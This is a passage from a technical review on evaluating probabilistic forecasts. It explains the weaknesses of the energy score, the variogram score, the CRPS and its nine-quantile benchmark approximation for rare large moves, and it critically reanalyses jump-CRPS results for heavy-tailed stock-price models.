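The rise is so small because the energy score averages over all directions, and the two distributions disagree sharply only in directions close to the difference between the stocks, which is always zero under the forecast. They agree exactly in the direction of either stock on its own.

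Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, made this weakness widely known. They studied pairs of normally distributed quantities. According to Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Pinson and Tastu found that the score is sensitive to errors in the mean but much less sensitive to errors in the variance and especially the correlation. In their worst case, the score changed by only 7% when the forecast had zero correlation and the truth was perfect correlation. Pic and colleagues add that Pinson and Tastu found the problem was worse with more quantities. Many practitioners became wary of the energy score as a result.

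### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed the weakness in 2015 with 5 and 15 quantities, and proposed the variogram score as a remedy:

VS(F, y) = Σ Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)².

For each pair of quantities, the variogram score compares the absolute difference between the two outcomes, raised to a power p, with the expected value of the same quantity under the forecast. The power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The weights w_ij let the user emphasise some pairs, such as nearby weather stations, where the dependence should be strongest.

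The variogram score is much more sensitive to the two-stock error. With p = 1 and all weights equal to 1, the expected score is 1.45 for the true distribution and 4.00 for the forecast with perfect correlation, a rise of 175%.

Pic and colleagues show that the variogram score is proper because each term is a squared error for the mean of |X_i − X_j|^p for one pair, and the true distribution gives the correct mean for every pair. It is not strictly proper because other distributions can give the same means. Most importantly, adding the same amount to every quantity leaves all the differences unchanged. If a model makes all ten stocks fall 5 percentage points further than they should, its variogram score doesn't change. The score can therefore supplement the CRPS or the energy score but can't replace either.

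Scheuerer and Hamill compared three versions of the variogram score with the energy score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only a forecast's means, variances and correlations. The true distributions were normal or Poisson. Alexander and colleagues report that only the variogram score with p = 0.5 ranked the forecasts correctly without difficulty.

Financial data give another reason to avoid p = 2. The score then contains fourth powers of the outcomes, and with a tail index of about 3 their average is infinite. A few extreme days would dominate the average score over any test period, and it would never converge as the period grew longer.

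### Is a 7% change too small to detect?

The percentage is misleading because most of the score doesn't depend on the forecast. In the two-stock example, 0.886 of the score comes from the stocks being unpredictable, and every forecaster's score includes it. Adding 100 to every energy score would shrink the rise from 7% to 0.06% without affecting any comparison between forecasts.

A test of the daily score differences is a better guide. The usual one, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average gap by its standard error. A result above about 2 is conventionally treated as more than luck. The table gives the expected result for the two-stock example after 100 independent days:

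| Score | True distribution | Perfect correlation | Rise | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS of each stock | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0% | 0 |
| Energy score | 0.886 | 0.945 | 7% | 7 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 1.45 | 4.00 | 175% | 7 |
| CRPS of the sum | 0.798 | 0.826 | 4% | 3 |
| CRPS of the difference | 0.798 | 1.128 | 41% | 10 |

The error raises the energy score by 7% and the variogram score by 175%, but the two scores detect it about equally well because the variogram score also varies far more from day to day.

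Ziel and Berk made this argument against Pinson and Tastu. They repeated the earlier study with 512 cases and 16,384 draws per forecast, and found the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. But the test results were much closer together. With a true correlation of zero, the test result for the energy score was about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideally suited to normal distributions, reached that level at 0.4 and −0.4, and the variogram score with p = 1 reached it at 0.6 and −0.5.

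A forecast correlation of 0.4 raises the expected energy score by only about 0.5% in this setting, and 512 cases were enough to detect that change. The finer differences between the scores may be noise. By symmetry, the energy score should detect 0.4 and −0.4 equally well when the true correlation is zero, but the thresholds in this run differed by 0.1.

A score that Ziel and Berk designed themselves supports their case. It multiplies the average CRPS by an energy score for the dependence alone. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, it rose by 12%, more than twice as much as the plain energy score, but it generally gave weaker test results.

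Their most interesting experiment involves an event that is certain to happen at an uncertain time. Someone showers every morning at six, seven or eight, which causes a spike in electricity use. One of the wrong forecasts gives each hour the correct distribution but treats the hours as independent, so that some mornings have no shower and others have three. The CRPS is the same for this forecast as for the true one. The energy score separated all seven wrong forecasts from the truth with only 32 cases, and its average test results ranged from about 4 to 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to separate at least one of them.

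For three of the seven wrong forecasts, the energy score needed about 1,000 ensemble members to reach its full power, while the variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32. Ziel and Berk used the fast estimate that compares each member only with its neighbour, so a full calculation would probably need fewer members. The number needed still matters for weather services, whose ensembles often have about 50.

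Alexander and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using more realistic models. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity indices, with eight series in each group. They treated each model in turn as the true one, generated 5,000 outcomes per date from it, and scored all eight models on those outcomes. Under the energy score, the average score across the models was 1.23 times the true model's score. Under the variogram score, this ratio was 2.79 for p = 0.5, 5.30 for p = 1 and 78.13 for p = 2.

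Alexander and colleagues also counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model had changing volatility and correlations, this happened in 31–32% of cases for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 39–42% for both the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and 50–54% for the variogram score with p = 2. The p = 2 version was wrong most often even though it had by far the largest relative change, and they warn against relying on relative change alone. With samples of 100 outcomes, the energy score sometimes ranked a wrong model above the true one. They recommend the variogram score with p = 0.5 for most settings.

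The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ziel and Berk tested the variogram score only with p = 1, and Alexander and colleagues did not run the Diebold–Mariano test. Counting wins on single outcomes leaves out the size of each win, so it does not measure how quickly the average score would identify the better model. The eight financial models also differed in their marginal distributions, so the comparison does not isolate errors in dependence.

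The evidence supports using the energy score together with a test of the score differences, and adding the variogram score with p = 0.5 as a second check on dependence. The energy score's main weakness is that it combines all aspects of a forecast into one number. If one model has better correlations and another has better spreads, the spreads can easily determine which model scores better, and you can't tell why from the energy score alone.

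### Scoring sums along a path

The user often cares about one combination of the quantities, such as the value of a portfolio or the total rainfall over a river basin. We can then compute that combination for each simulated path and for the actual outcome, and score it with the ordinary CRPS. Pic and colleagues prove that this score is proper for any such transformation, including a maximum, a minimum or the share of locations above a threshold. It is usually not strictly proper, because many joint distributions give the same distribution for the combination.

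Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models*, use this check on a model built for series with sudden jumps. They note that the average CRPS does not penalise a model for "sampling incoherent paths" if the distribution at each time is right. They therefore add up the values along each path before scoring. In one test, they forecast the electricity use of 18 households for each of the next 30 minutes and scored the half-hour total. Given the previous 512 minutes of data, their model had a CRPS of 0.0630 kilowatt-hours for the total, against 0.0705 and 0.0779 for two competitors. (They call this the "energy CRPS", but it refers to electrical energy and has nothing to do with the energy score.)

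The model's lead over the competitors was 9% and 16% on the minute-by-minute CRPS, and 11% and 19% when each path is added up into a total. The slightly larger lead on the totals might reflect more coherent paths, but the CRPS of a total also depends on the distribution for each minute, so the comparison can't establish that.

A sum can also be a poor choice for finding errors in dependence. In the two-stock table, the CRPS of the sum detects the false correlation less well than the energy score does, and the CRPS of the difference detects it best. A bank that owns both stocks should still score the sum, because the sum determines what the bank gains or loses. But a trader who buys one stock and sells the other should score the difference. The forecast with perfect correlation would be useless to this trader, because it predicts that the trade can never make or lose money.

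## Why the average score hides errors about rare large moves

Suppose a share index's daily percentage change follows N(0,1) on 99% of days. On the other 1%, the jump days, it follows N(0,100), which has a standard deviation of 10. Nobody can tell in advance which days will be jump days, so the true distribution G is a mixture of the two distributions. A forecaster who ignores the jumps issues F = N(0,1) every day.

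The expected CRPS is 0.6329 for the true distribution and 0.6331 for the forecast, so ignoring the jumps raises the expected score by 0.00018, or 0.03%. But the index moves by more than 5 about once in 160 days, while under the forecast it would do so about once in 1.7 million days. The forecast probability of such a move is too low by a factor of more than 10,000.

This small percentage difference is hard to detect, unlike the one in the two-stock example. The daily difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0055, thirty times its mean. The expected gap reaches two standard errors only after about 3,700 independent days, or more than 14 years of trading. Counting the large moves would reveal the forecast's error much sooner. The true chance of at least one move beyond 5 in 500 days is 95%, but under the forecast it is 0.03%.

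### The penalty is the square of a small probability

Write J for the distribution on jump days and p for the probability of a jump day. Then G = (1 − p)F + pJ, so at every threshold the gap between the forecast and the truth is F − G = p(F − J). The excess score is the integral of the squared gap:

excess = p² ∫ (F(x) − J(x))² dx.

The integral is a distance between the calm-day and jump-day distributions and doesn't depend on how often jumps happen. Here it is 1.81, and multiplying it by 0.01² gives 0.00018.

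| Probability of a jump day | Moves beyond 5 | Cost of ignoring jumps | As a share of the true distribution's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day in 16 | 0.018 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1 day in 32 | 0.0045 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 day in 162 | 0.00018 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1 day in 1,620 | 0.0000018 | 0.0003% |

When jumps become ten times rarer, the penalty for ignoring them becomes a hundred times smaller. This is because the CRPS adds up Brier scores across thresholds, and an error in a probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of that error. The true probability of a rise of more than 5 is 0.31%, and the forecast probability is practically zero, so the increase at that threshold is about 0.00001. Forecasting 40% for an event with a 50% chance raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, a thousand times as much.

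A small error about calm days can therefore raise the average CRPS more than leaving out jumps entirely. Suppose a second model has the right jump probability and jump distribution, but its standard deviation on calm days is 5% too large. Its excess score is 0.00034, nearly twice that of the model without jumps. Given enough data, a bank that picked the model with the lower average CRPS would pick the model without jumps, which gives a move of 10 practically zero probability.

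The square also removes the direction of the error. If a forecaster gives jumps probability r, the excess is (p − r)² × 1.81. When the true probability p is 1%, overstating it as 2% produces the same excess as setting it to zero.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, make a similar point with Pareto distributions, a standard family for heavy-tailed data. They multiply both parameters of the true distribution, its scale and its tail heaviness, by the same factor. They conclude that the CRPS cannot separate a forecaster who doubles the true extreme quantiles from one who halves them, since both score about 0.7. This is slightly overstated, because in their lighter-tailed example their formula gives 0.79 for doubled parameters and 0.68 for halved ones, against 0.58 for the truth. But the doubled forecast ties with one whose parameters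 are about 0.3 times the true values, so a forecaster who overstates the risk can get the same average score as one who understates it. The same paper proves that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The energy score has the same weakness. If a crash hits all ten of a bank's stocks on 1% of days, a model that leaves out the crashes has an excess score of 0.01² times the energy distance between the joint distributions on ordinary days and on crash days.

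### Large moves raise every forecast's score alike

Jumps matter little to the average score, even though a day with a large move gets a large CRPS. The forecast without jumps scores an average of 7.45 on jump days and 0.56 on calm days. Jump days are 1% of all days and account for 12% of that forecast's average score.

The true distribution also scores badly on those days. To see why, raise the outcome y slightly. Thresholds just above y switch from contributing (1 − F(y))² to contributing F(y)², so the slope of the CRPS in the outcome is

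F(y)² − (1 − F(y))² = 2F(y) − 1.

Far above the forecast, F(y) is close to 1 and so is the slope. The one-for-one growth that we saw for normal forecasts therefore holds for any forecast. Taillardat and colleagues write the CRPS in a form that shows the same thing:

CRPS(F, y) = y + 2(1 − F(y)) E[X − y | X > y] − 2E[X F(X)].

As y grows, the middle term approaches zero. The last term doesn't depend on the outcome, so the score approaches y minus a constant. The constant is 0.564 for the forecast without jumps and 0.633 for the true distribution, so the true distribution's score can never be better by more than 0.069 on any day, even if the index moves by 50.

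When the index moves by 10, the forecast without jumps scores 9.436 and the true distribution scores 9.384. Averaged over all jump days, the true distribution's score is better by 0.036, or about half a percent. Only one day in a hundred is a jump day, and on calm days the forecast without jumps scores very slightly better, because all its probability lies where calm days fall. It has the better score on about two days in three. Large moves therefore add a lot to the average score and cause much of its random variation, but they add very little to the difference between forecasts.

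*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) also argues that common scores for time series, including the CRPS and the quantile loss, are insensitive to errors in the tails because they average over time steps.

### The logarithmic score on the same days

The logarithmic score, −log f(y), is far more sensitive to the missing jumps. Its expected value is 1.48 for the true distribution and 1.91 for the forecast without jumps. The table compares the two scores for particular outcomes.

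| Outcome | CRPS, no jumps | CRPS, true distribution | Log score, no jumps | Log score, true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.237 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 4.436 | 4.407 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 9.436 | 9.384 | 50.9 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 19.436 | 19.369 | 200.9 | 9.8 |

The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of their densities, while the difference in CRPS depends on gaps between probabilities. At an outcome of 10, both densities are tiny, so the gap between them is tiny too. But the true density is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the forecast density, so the logarithmic scores differ by 42.6. Ignoring jumps therefore worsens the expected logarithmic score by an amount roughly proportional to the probability of a jump, rather than to the square of that probability as with the CRPS.

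This sensitivity comes with several drawbacks. The first is that the logarithmic score requires a density, which an ensemble doesn't have. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give this as the reason weather services rely on the CRPS. One can smooth the members into a density, but beyond the outermost member the result depends mostly on the smoothing method. In our example, 60% of 50-member ensembles drawn from the true distribution contain no draw from a jump day, so the logarithmic score of such an ensemble after a jump would mainly test the smoothing.

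The score can also be infinite, as we saw for yes/no events. Even when it is finite, one day can dominate the average over a long test. A single move of 20, whether real or caused by a mistyped price, adds 0.8 to the 250-day average of the forecast without jumps. For economic forecasts, *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers the CRPS partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

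The CRPS isn't robust in Bolin and Wallin's stricter sense either. They propose a version that is, but it would be the wrong choice here because the outliers are the days we want to learn about. The logarithmic score is a useful second score if a model supplies a formula for its density and the data are clean. It is much harder to trust for simulated ensembles.

### Turbulent periods dominate the average

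We saw that a volatile series can dominate the average when a test averages the CRPS over several series. Volatile periods can dominate the average of a single series in the same way.

Suppose a year has 230 calm days, when the standard deviation is 1%, and 20 turbulent days, when it is 5%, and a forecaster issues the right distribution on each day. The turbulent days are 8% of the year but account for 30% of the expected score. If the forecaster instead doubles the spread every day, the turbulent days also account for 30% of the resulting increase in the expected score.

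Bolin and Wallin point out that in spatial statistics, the effect favours models that predict well at isolated locations. Predictions are more uncertain there, so those locations count more than ones with plenty of nearby data, where accurate forecasts should be possible.

Their remedy is the scaled CRPS. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

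The first term divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by the forecast's spread. Alone, this term would reward forecasters for inflating the spread, but the logarithm removes that incentive. The score is proper even though its divisor depends on the forecast. Bolin and Wallin call it locally scale invariant, which means that a small mistake of a given relative size worsens the expected score by the same amount at every scale. With normal distributions, this also holds for large mistakes in the spread. Forecasting twice the true standard deviation worsens the expected score by 0.137, whether the true value is 0.1 or 1.

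Scale dependence is sometimes desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. A bank that cares about losses in money may likewise want turbulent days to count for more. However, *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) applies scale invariance to extreme rainfall, where the ordinary CRPS can give misleading comparisons across locations with different amounts of rain.

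Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, scored temperature forecasts over land in 2022 with both the CRPS and the scaled CRPS. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 25% under the CRPS and by a similar amount under the scaled CRPS. The gain therefore didn't come only from places where temperature is hard to predict.

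But neither version shows how well a model forecasts extremes. Giving turbulent periods more weight mostly rewards a model for getting the ordinary days in those periods right. In the jump example, the excess under the scaled CRPS is 0.0036, and it still shrinks roughly with the square of the jump probability. In Wessel and colleagues' results, two forecasts had similar average scores but differed more on extremes. WeatherGen, another AI model, improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 17% under the CRPS, and a statistical correction of the ensemble improved on it by 14%. Under the Brier score for the probability of record-breaking heat, the improvements were 21% and 14%.

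### Benchmarks that stop at the 10% and 90% quantiles

The examples so far use the full CRPS, but many benchmarks for time-series models use the quantile approximation described earlier with only nine levels (10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%), which leaves out the outer tails. Two forecasts with the same nine quantiles get the same score for every outcome.

For example, suppose the true distribution is N(0,1), whose 10% and 90% quantiles are −1.28 and 1.28. Three forecasters match it between those two values. The first also has the correct tails. The second puts 10% probability at each of −1.28 and 1.28, so it gives larger moves zero probability. The third puts 5% at each of −10, −1.28, 1.28 and 10.

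| Forecast beyond ±1.28 | Probability of a move beyond 5 | Excess, nine levels | Excess, full CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tails | 1 in 1.7 million | 0 | 0 |
| No tails | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Half the tail at ±10 | 10% | 0 | 0.039 |

The full CRPS rises by 0.9% for the forecast without tails and by 7% for the one whose tails are far too heavy. The nine-level score doesn't change, because the forecast beyond the outer quantiles doesn't affect it. Large outcomes still raise it, one for one on average. In the jump example, where the nine quantiles of the two distributions differ slightly, the penalty for ignoring jumps is 0.00018 with the full CRPS and about 0.00002 with the nine-level score.

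The nine-level score also overestimates the CRPS for a correct N(0,1) forecast, averaging 0.617 instead of 0.564, because it leaves out the outer levels, where pinball losses are smallest.

This approximation is common in current benchmarks. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a family of pretrained forecasting models, describes how three benchmarks score forecasts. GIFT-Eval, which has become the standard benchmark for such models, uses the nine levels on 97 tasks and calls the result the CRPS. TIME, released in 2026, uses the same scoring on 98 tasks with newer data. The 2025 benchmark fev-bench uses the same levels on its 100 tasks but calls the result a scaled quantile loss, which is a more accurate name. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) uses the nine-level formula for 187 industrial forecasting tasks and describes it as the standard approximation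 to the CRPS.

The practice extends to finance. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, present a method for forecasting series with changing volatility and test it on data that include S&P 500 industrial stocks. They note that these data have heavy tails even after a correction for volatility. But they compute the CRPS from only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so it can't show whether the method captures those tails. They also report how often outcomes fall inside 90% intervals, which extend slightly further into the tails.

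Some models produce no quantiles beyond the nine levels. *Zeus* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs exactly those nine and tests its probabilistic forecasts on GIFT-Eval. The model t0-alpha outputs only five, from 10% to 90%. If a user asks for the 99% quantile, its software returns the 90% quantile. Meyer and colleagues found that only 89.3% of outcomes on GIFT-Eval fell below this supposed 99% quantile, so outcomes exceeded it more than ten times as often as they should.

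They then attached exponential tails to the model's outer quantiles without retraining it. The share of outcomes below the 99% quantile rose to 98.4%, and the quantile loss at that level fell from 0.164 to 0.088. Despite this large improvement in the tails, the model's official CRPS did not change, because it uses only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, which stayed the same.

Meyer and colleagues also compared t0-alpha with three other models on 12 of the 97 tasks. The table sets those results beside each model's CRPS on the whole benchmark, where the model scored is the original version of Toto:

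| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS | Outcomes below the "99% quantile" | Outcomes inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 0.489 | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| t0-alpha, as released | 0.494 | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, tails added | 0.494 | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| Toto | 0.517 | 97.6% | 78.3% |

TiRex also returns its 90% quantile when a user asks for the 99% one. Yet TiRex scores within 1% of Chronos-2, which was trained on 21 quantile levels, including 1% and 99%. Toto has the worst score in the table, but its 99% quantile is far better than TiRex's. A model with good tails can still have a poor centre. The 80% intervals of Chronos-2, for example, are clearly too narrow.

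The choice of quantile levels can also affect which model wins. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) compared a simple method that resamples past values and past errors with DeepNPTS, a neural network whose 95% intervals contained only 66% of outcomes. DeepNPTS lost on five of six datasets under a CRPS computed from 100 simulated values, but on only three under a nine-level quantile loss. Leaving out the outer quantiles tends to help a model with intervals this narrow, though part of the difference may come from how the quantile loss was normalised. Over all 380 test windows, both scores clearly favoured the simple method.

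Adding more quantile levels brings the approximation closer to the full CRPS, but the full CRPS is itself insensitive to rare jumps. Even a grid of all 99 percentiles would mostly miss the jumps in our example, because the 99% quantile is 2.33 under the forecast without jumps and only 2.51 under the true distribution. The two distributions differ clearly only further into the tail, where the 99.9% quantiles are 3.1 and 12.8.

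## Jump CRPS: scoring only the largest observed moves

Errors about jumps barely affect the average CRPS because almost all the days it covers are ordinary. Jump CRPS is the ordinary CRPS averaged only over the cases with the largest observed moves. *Variational Inference for Lévy Process-Driven SDEs via Neural Tilting* (Kındap, Opper and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a model of stock prices, alongside the average CRPS and the energy score.

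To compute it, choose a percentile, such as the 90th, 95th, 97.5th or 99th. Find the threshold u that this percentage of the observed moves stay below. Keep the cases in which the move exceeded u, compute the CRPS of each forecast, and take the average. If size means absolute size, the formula is

jump CRPS = Σ 1{|y_i| > u} CRPS(F_i, y_i) / Σ 1{|y_i| > u},

where y_i is the observed move in case i and F_i is the forecast for it. The term 1{|y_i| > u} is 1 for a large move and 0 otherwise, so the denominator is the number of large moves. With 1,000 forecasts and the 99th percentile, it is 10. For a point forecast, jump CRPS is the mean absolute error on the large moves.

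*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to weather forecasts, weighting each grid cell by its area. It keeps only the cases in which temperature or wind broke the local record for that month, and calls the result record-conditioned CRPS.

In the example with jumps on 1% of days, the 99th percentile of absolute moves is 3.03. On days with larger moves, the average CRPS is 7.85 for the forecast without jumps and 7.81 for the true distribution. The gap is 0.039 (0.5%), compared with 0.00018 (0.03%) over all days. The true distribution scores better on every selected day, but on only about a third of all days. Jump CRPS therefore makes the missing jumps much easier to detect. However, selecting days by their outcome makes the score improper, because an exaggerated forecast can score better than the true distribution.

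### Choices that change the result

Jump CRPS can differ for the same forecasts depending on whether the largest moves are selected by signed or absolute change. Taking the 99th percentile of signed changes keeps only the largest rises, so a model could misjudge every crash without affecting its score. Absolute changes include large falls as well. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) defines a related metric, "Tail", as the share of observed returns above a positive threshold for which the model's prediction was also above it, so it covers large rises only.

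When several series share one threshold, the most volatile can account for all the events. Suppose we pool equal numbers of days for the share index and the cryptocurrency from earlier, both normal, with standard deviations of 1% and 5%. The 99th percentile of the pooled absolute moves is 11.6%. The index practically never moves that much, so all the events come from the cryptocurrency. Using each series' own 99th percentile as its threshold gives both the same number of events, but the scores still need to be put on a common scale.

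The selected moves also depend on the period used to compute the percentile. A percentile taken over a whole test period selects moves mostly from turbulent weeks, while one taken within each week also selects some moves from calm weeks that are too small to be called jumps. A threshold from earlier data, like Van Velthoven and colleagues' records for 1979–2021, doesn't depend on the test outcomes, but it can leave very few events. At their most extreme threshold, Van Velthoven and colleagues had 28 heat events, 203 cold events and 200 wind events in 2022. Each event is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave could account for several of the 28. They use the conditional score only as a descriptive diagnostic.

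A report of jump CRPS should therefore state:

- whether "large" refers to signed or absolute moves
- whether the percentile is pooled or separate for each series, and which period it comes from
- how many events exceed it
- how uncertain the average is

For forecasts of a price path, readers also need to know whether the score applies to the hourly change or to the price after that change.

*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) is a good example of such reporting. It tests forecasts of rainfall and temperature up to four weeks ahead. It labels its scores on extreme cases "conditional verification" and states that there are 120 cases, 60 for each variable. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the cases, using the same resampled cases for both models. It also reports a score over all dates for the probability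 of exceeding local monthly thresholds.

The name of a tail score isn't enough to identify it. The "Tail-CRPS" in *DeepLévy* (2026) includes every case but integrates only below the forecast's own 10% quantile and above its 90% quantile, so the range of integration differs between models. The paper defends the comparison by arguing that it scores all methods under the same rule.

Kındap and colleagues define jump CRPS as the CRPS on "the subset of price increments exceeding the p-th percentile". They do not specify whether the increments are signed or absolute, whether the percentiles are pooled or separate, or how many events the subset contains.

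### A model with heavy-tailed jumps and its Gaussian twin

Kındap and colleagues' model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes through a predictable drift and random shocks. The shocks are jumps from a stable process, a kind of random motion whose jump sizes have a power-law tail. The exponent, α, is between 1.1 and 1.9 in their experiments, so jumps twice as large are only about two to four times rarer.

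Such a model is hard to fit to data. The method uses a neural network to reweight, or "tilt", the jumps so that simulated paths agree with the observed prices. For forecasting, it removes the tilt and simulates from the learned drift and the original heavy-tailed jumps. The Gaussian twin has the same drift network and fitting procedure, but normal shocks and continuous paths. Comparing the two is meant to isolate the effect of the shocks.

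The stock data are hourly log-prices of ten technology companies, including Nvidia (NVDA) and Alphabet (GOOGL), from June 2024 to April 2026. Kındap and colleagues fitted each model to a 30-day window, forecast the next two days, and repeated this for 302 to 314 non-overlapping forecast periods. They chose α by trying nine values.

The strongest competitor was Neural MJD (Gao, Leng and Liao, 2025), a neural version of Robert Merton's jump-diffusion model, which adds occasional jumps to continuous random motion. The network predicts the series' volatility, how often it will jump and how large the jumps will be. Jump sizes follow a normal distribution on the log-price scale, so their distribution has thin tails.

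### Nearly equal averages, different scores on large moves

The table gives the results when each model forecast all ten stocks together. DeepAR is a neural network that outputs a distribution, and DLinear is a linear model that gives a point forecast. The last column shows how often the outcome fell inside an interval that should contain it half the time.

| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Jump CRPS, 90th percentile | Jump CRPS, 99th percentile | Outcomes in the 50% interval |
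|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed model | 0.499 | 2.020 | 0.725 | 1.015 | 45.8% |
| Neural MJD | 0.504 | 2.024 | 0.799 | 1.224 | 9.6% |
| DLinear | 0.526 | 2.137 | 0.850 | 1.288 | – |
| DeepAR | 0.549 | 2.222 | 0.874 | 1.261 | 14.6% |
| Gaussian twin | 0.556 | 2.237 | 0.766 | 1.093 | 54.1% |

These scores must be in rescaled units, because an error of 0.5 in the log-price would make the forecast price 65% too high or 39% too low.

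The heavy-tailed model and Neural MJD have almost the same average scores, differing by 1% on the CRPS and 0.2% on the energy score. But on moves beyond the 99th percentile, the heavy-tailed model's score is 17% lower than Neural MJD's.

We can also work out the models' average scores on the other moves, because the average CRPS is 10% of the jump CRPS at the 90th percentile plus 90% of the average score on the remaining moves. Van Velthoven and colleagues split their averages into extreme and other cases in the same way. If the columns cover the same cases, the heavy-tailed model averages 0.474 on the smaller 90% of moves and Neural MJD averages 0.471. Neural MJD would then be very slightly better on ordinary moves and worse on large ones, with the two differences nearly canceling in the average.

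Kındap and colleagues suggest that Neural MJD's jump CRPS is worse because the model under-represents "the most extreme joint moves". Jump CRPS scores one stock at a time, so it can't show whether a model under-represents joint moves. Their own model also draws the jumps of the ten stocks independently, so apart from any common drift it has no mechanism for a crash that hits them all in the same hour.

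Neural MJD's overconfidence seems a more likely explanation. Its 50% intervals contain fewer than 10% of outcomes, so its distributions are far too narrow even in the centre. The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which is close to zero for a very narrow forecast. Such a forecast therefore gets a poor score on every large move, whatever the shape of its tails.

The Gaussian twin has thin-tailed shocks and can't jump, yet it has the second-best jump CRPS at all four percentiles, ahead of Neural MJD. Its intervals are also much closer to the right width. This is further evidence that a model without jumps can rank well on jump CRPS if its spread is sensible.

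The twin has the worst average CRPS in the table, 0.057 worse than the heavy-tailed model's, but large moves explain little of the difference. The gap on the largest 10% of moves is 0.041, and because these are a tenth of all moves, they contribute only about 0.004 to the overall difference. The remaining moves contribute the other 0.053. On these figures, the heavy-tailed shocks mostly improved forecasts of ordinary moves. This is plausible because a Gaussian model fitted to a month with one large jump has to raise its volatility for the whole month, which makes its forecasts too wide in quiet hours.

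The heavy-tailed model's tails may be too heavy. Its jumps have infinite variance because α is below 2, while in Cont's list most market returns have a tail index between two and five. The model's 90% intervals are somewhat too narrow, containing 82.7% of outcomes against 86.4% for the Gaussian twin, but these figures don't show whether it gives the right probability to moves far outside those intervals.

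### Does the advantage grow in the tail?

Kındap and colleagues also forecast NVDA and GOOGL separately. On NVDA, their model had an average CRPS of 0.432, against 0.545 for Neural MJD, 0.556 for DeepAR and 0.663 for the Gaussian twin. On GOOGL, it scored 0.435, and the next-best model, DeepAR, scored 0.536. Their model also had the best jump CRPS at every percentile for both stocks.

They conclude from the NVDA results that their model's advantage "is concentrated in the tails", because its lead over DeepAR, the next-best model on jump CRPS, grows from 0.186 at the 90th percentile to 0.277 at the 99th. But DeepAR's score also rises, from 1.000 to 1.749, so the relative lead falls from 19% to 16%. The table shows the heavy-tailed model's lead in both forms, with percentages of the competitor's score in brackets.

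| Comparison | All moves | Beyond the 90th percentile | Beyond the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDA, against DeepAR | 0.124 (22%) | 0.186 (19%) | 0.277 (16%) |
| GOOGL, against DeepAR | 0.101 (19%) | 0.159 (16%) | 0.114 (6%) |
| Ten stocks, against Neural MJD | 0.005 (1%) | 0.074 (9%) | 0.209 (17%) |
| Ten stocks, against the Gaussian twin | 0.057 (10%) | 0.041 (5%) | 0.078 (7%) |

For NVDA and GOOGL, the heavy-tailed model's relative lead is largest over all moves and smallest on the most extreme ones. On GOOGL, even the absolute lead shrinks between the 90th and 99th percentiles. At the 97.5th, the heavy-tailed model scores 1.430 and Neural MJD 1.455, less than 2% apart. Kındap and colleagues write that the GOOGL results follow the same pattern as NVDA's. The same model does come first on both stocks, but its lead changes differently. Only the ten-stock comparison with Neural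 MJD shows a lead that clearly grows in both absolute and relative terms.

Neither the absolute nor the relative gap cleanly measures how well a model describes the tail. Raising the threshold adds roughly the same amount to every model's score, which tends to shrink relative gaps. Absolute gaps can grow just because one forecast is wider. Of the two normal forecasts from earlier, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the wider one scores better by 0.25 (17%) when the outcome is 2 and by 0.53 (15%) when the outcome is 4. As on NVDA, the absolute lead grows and the relative lead shrinks, even though neither forecast has a heavy tail.

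So the NVDA result is good evidence that the heavy-tailed model beats DeepAR on large moves, but it does little to show that heavy tails are the reason, especially since Kındap and colleagues found that DeepAR's intervals contained far too few outcomes at every level.

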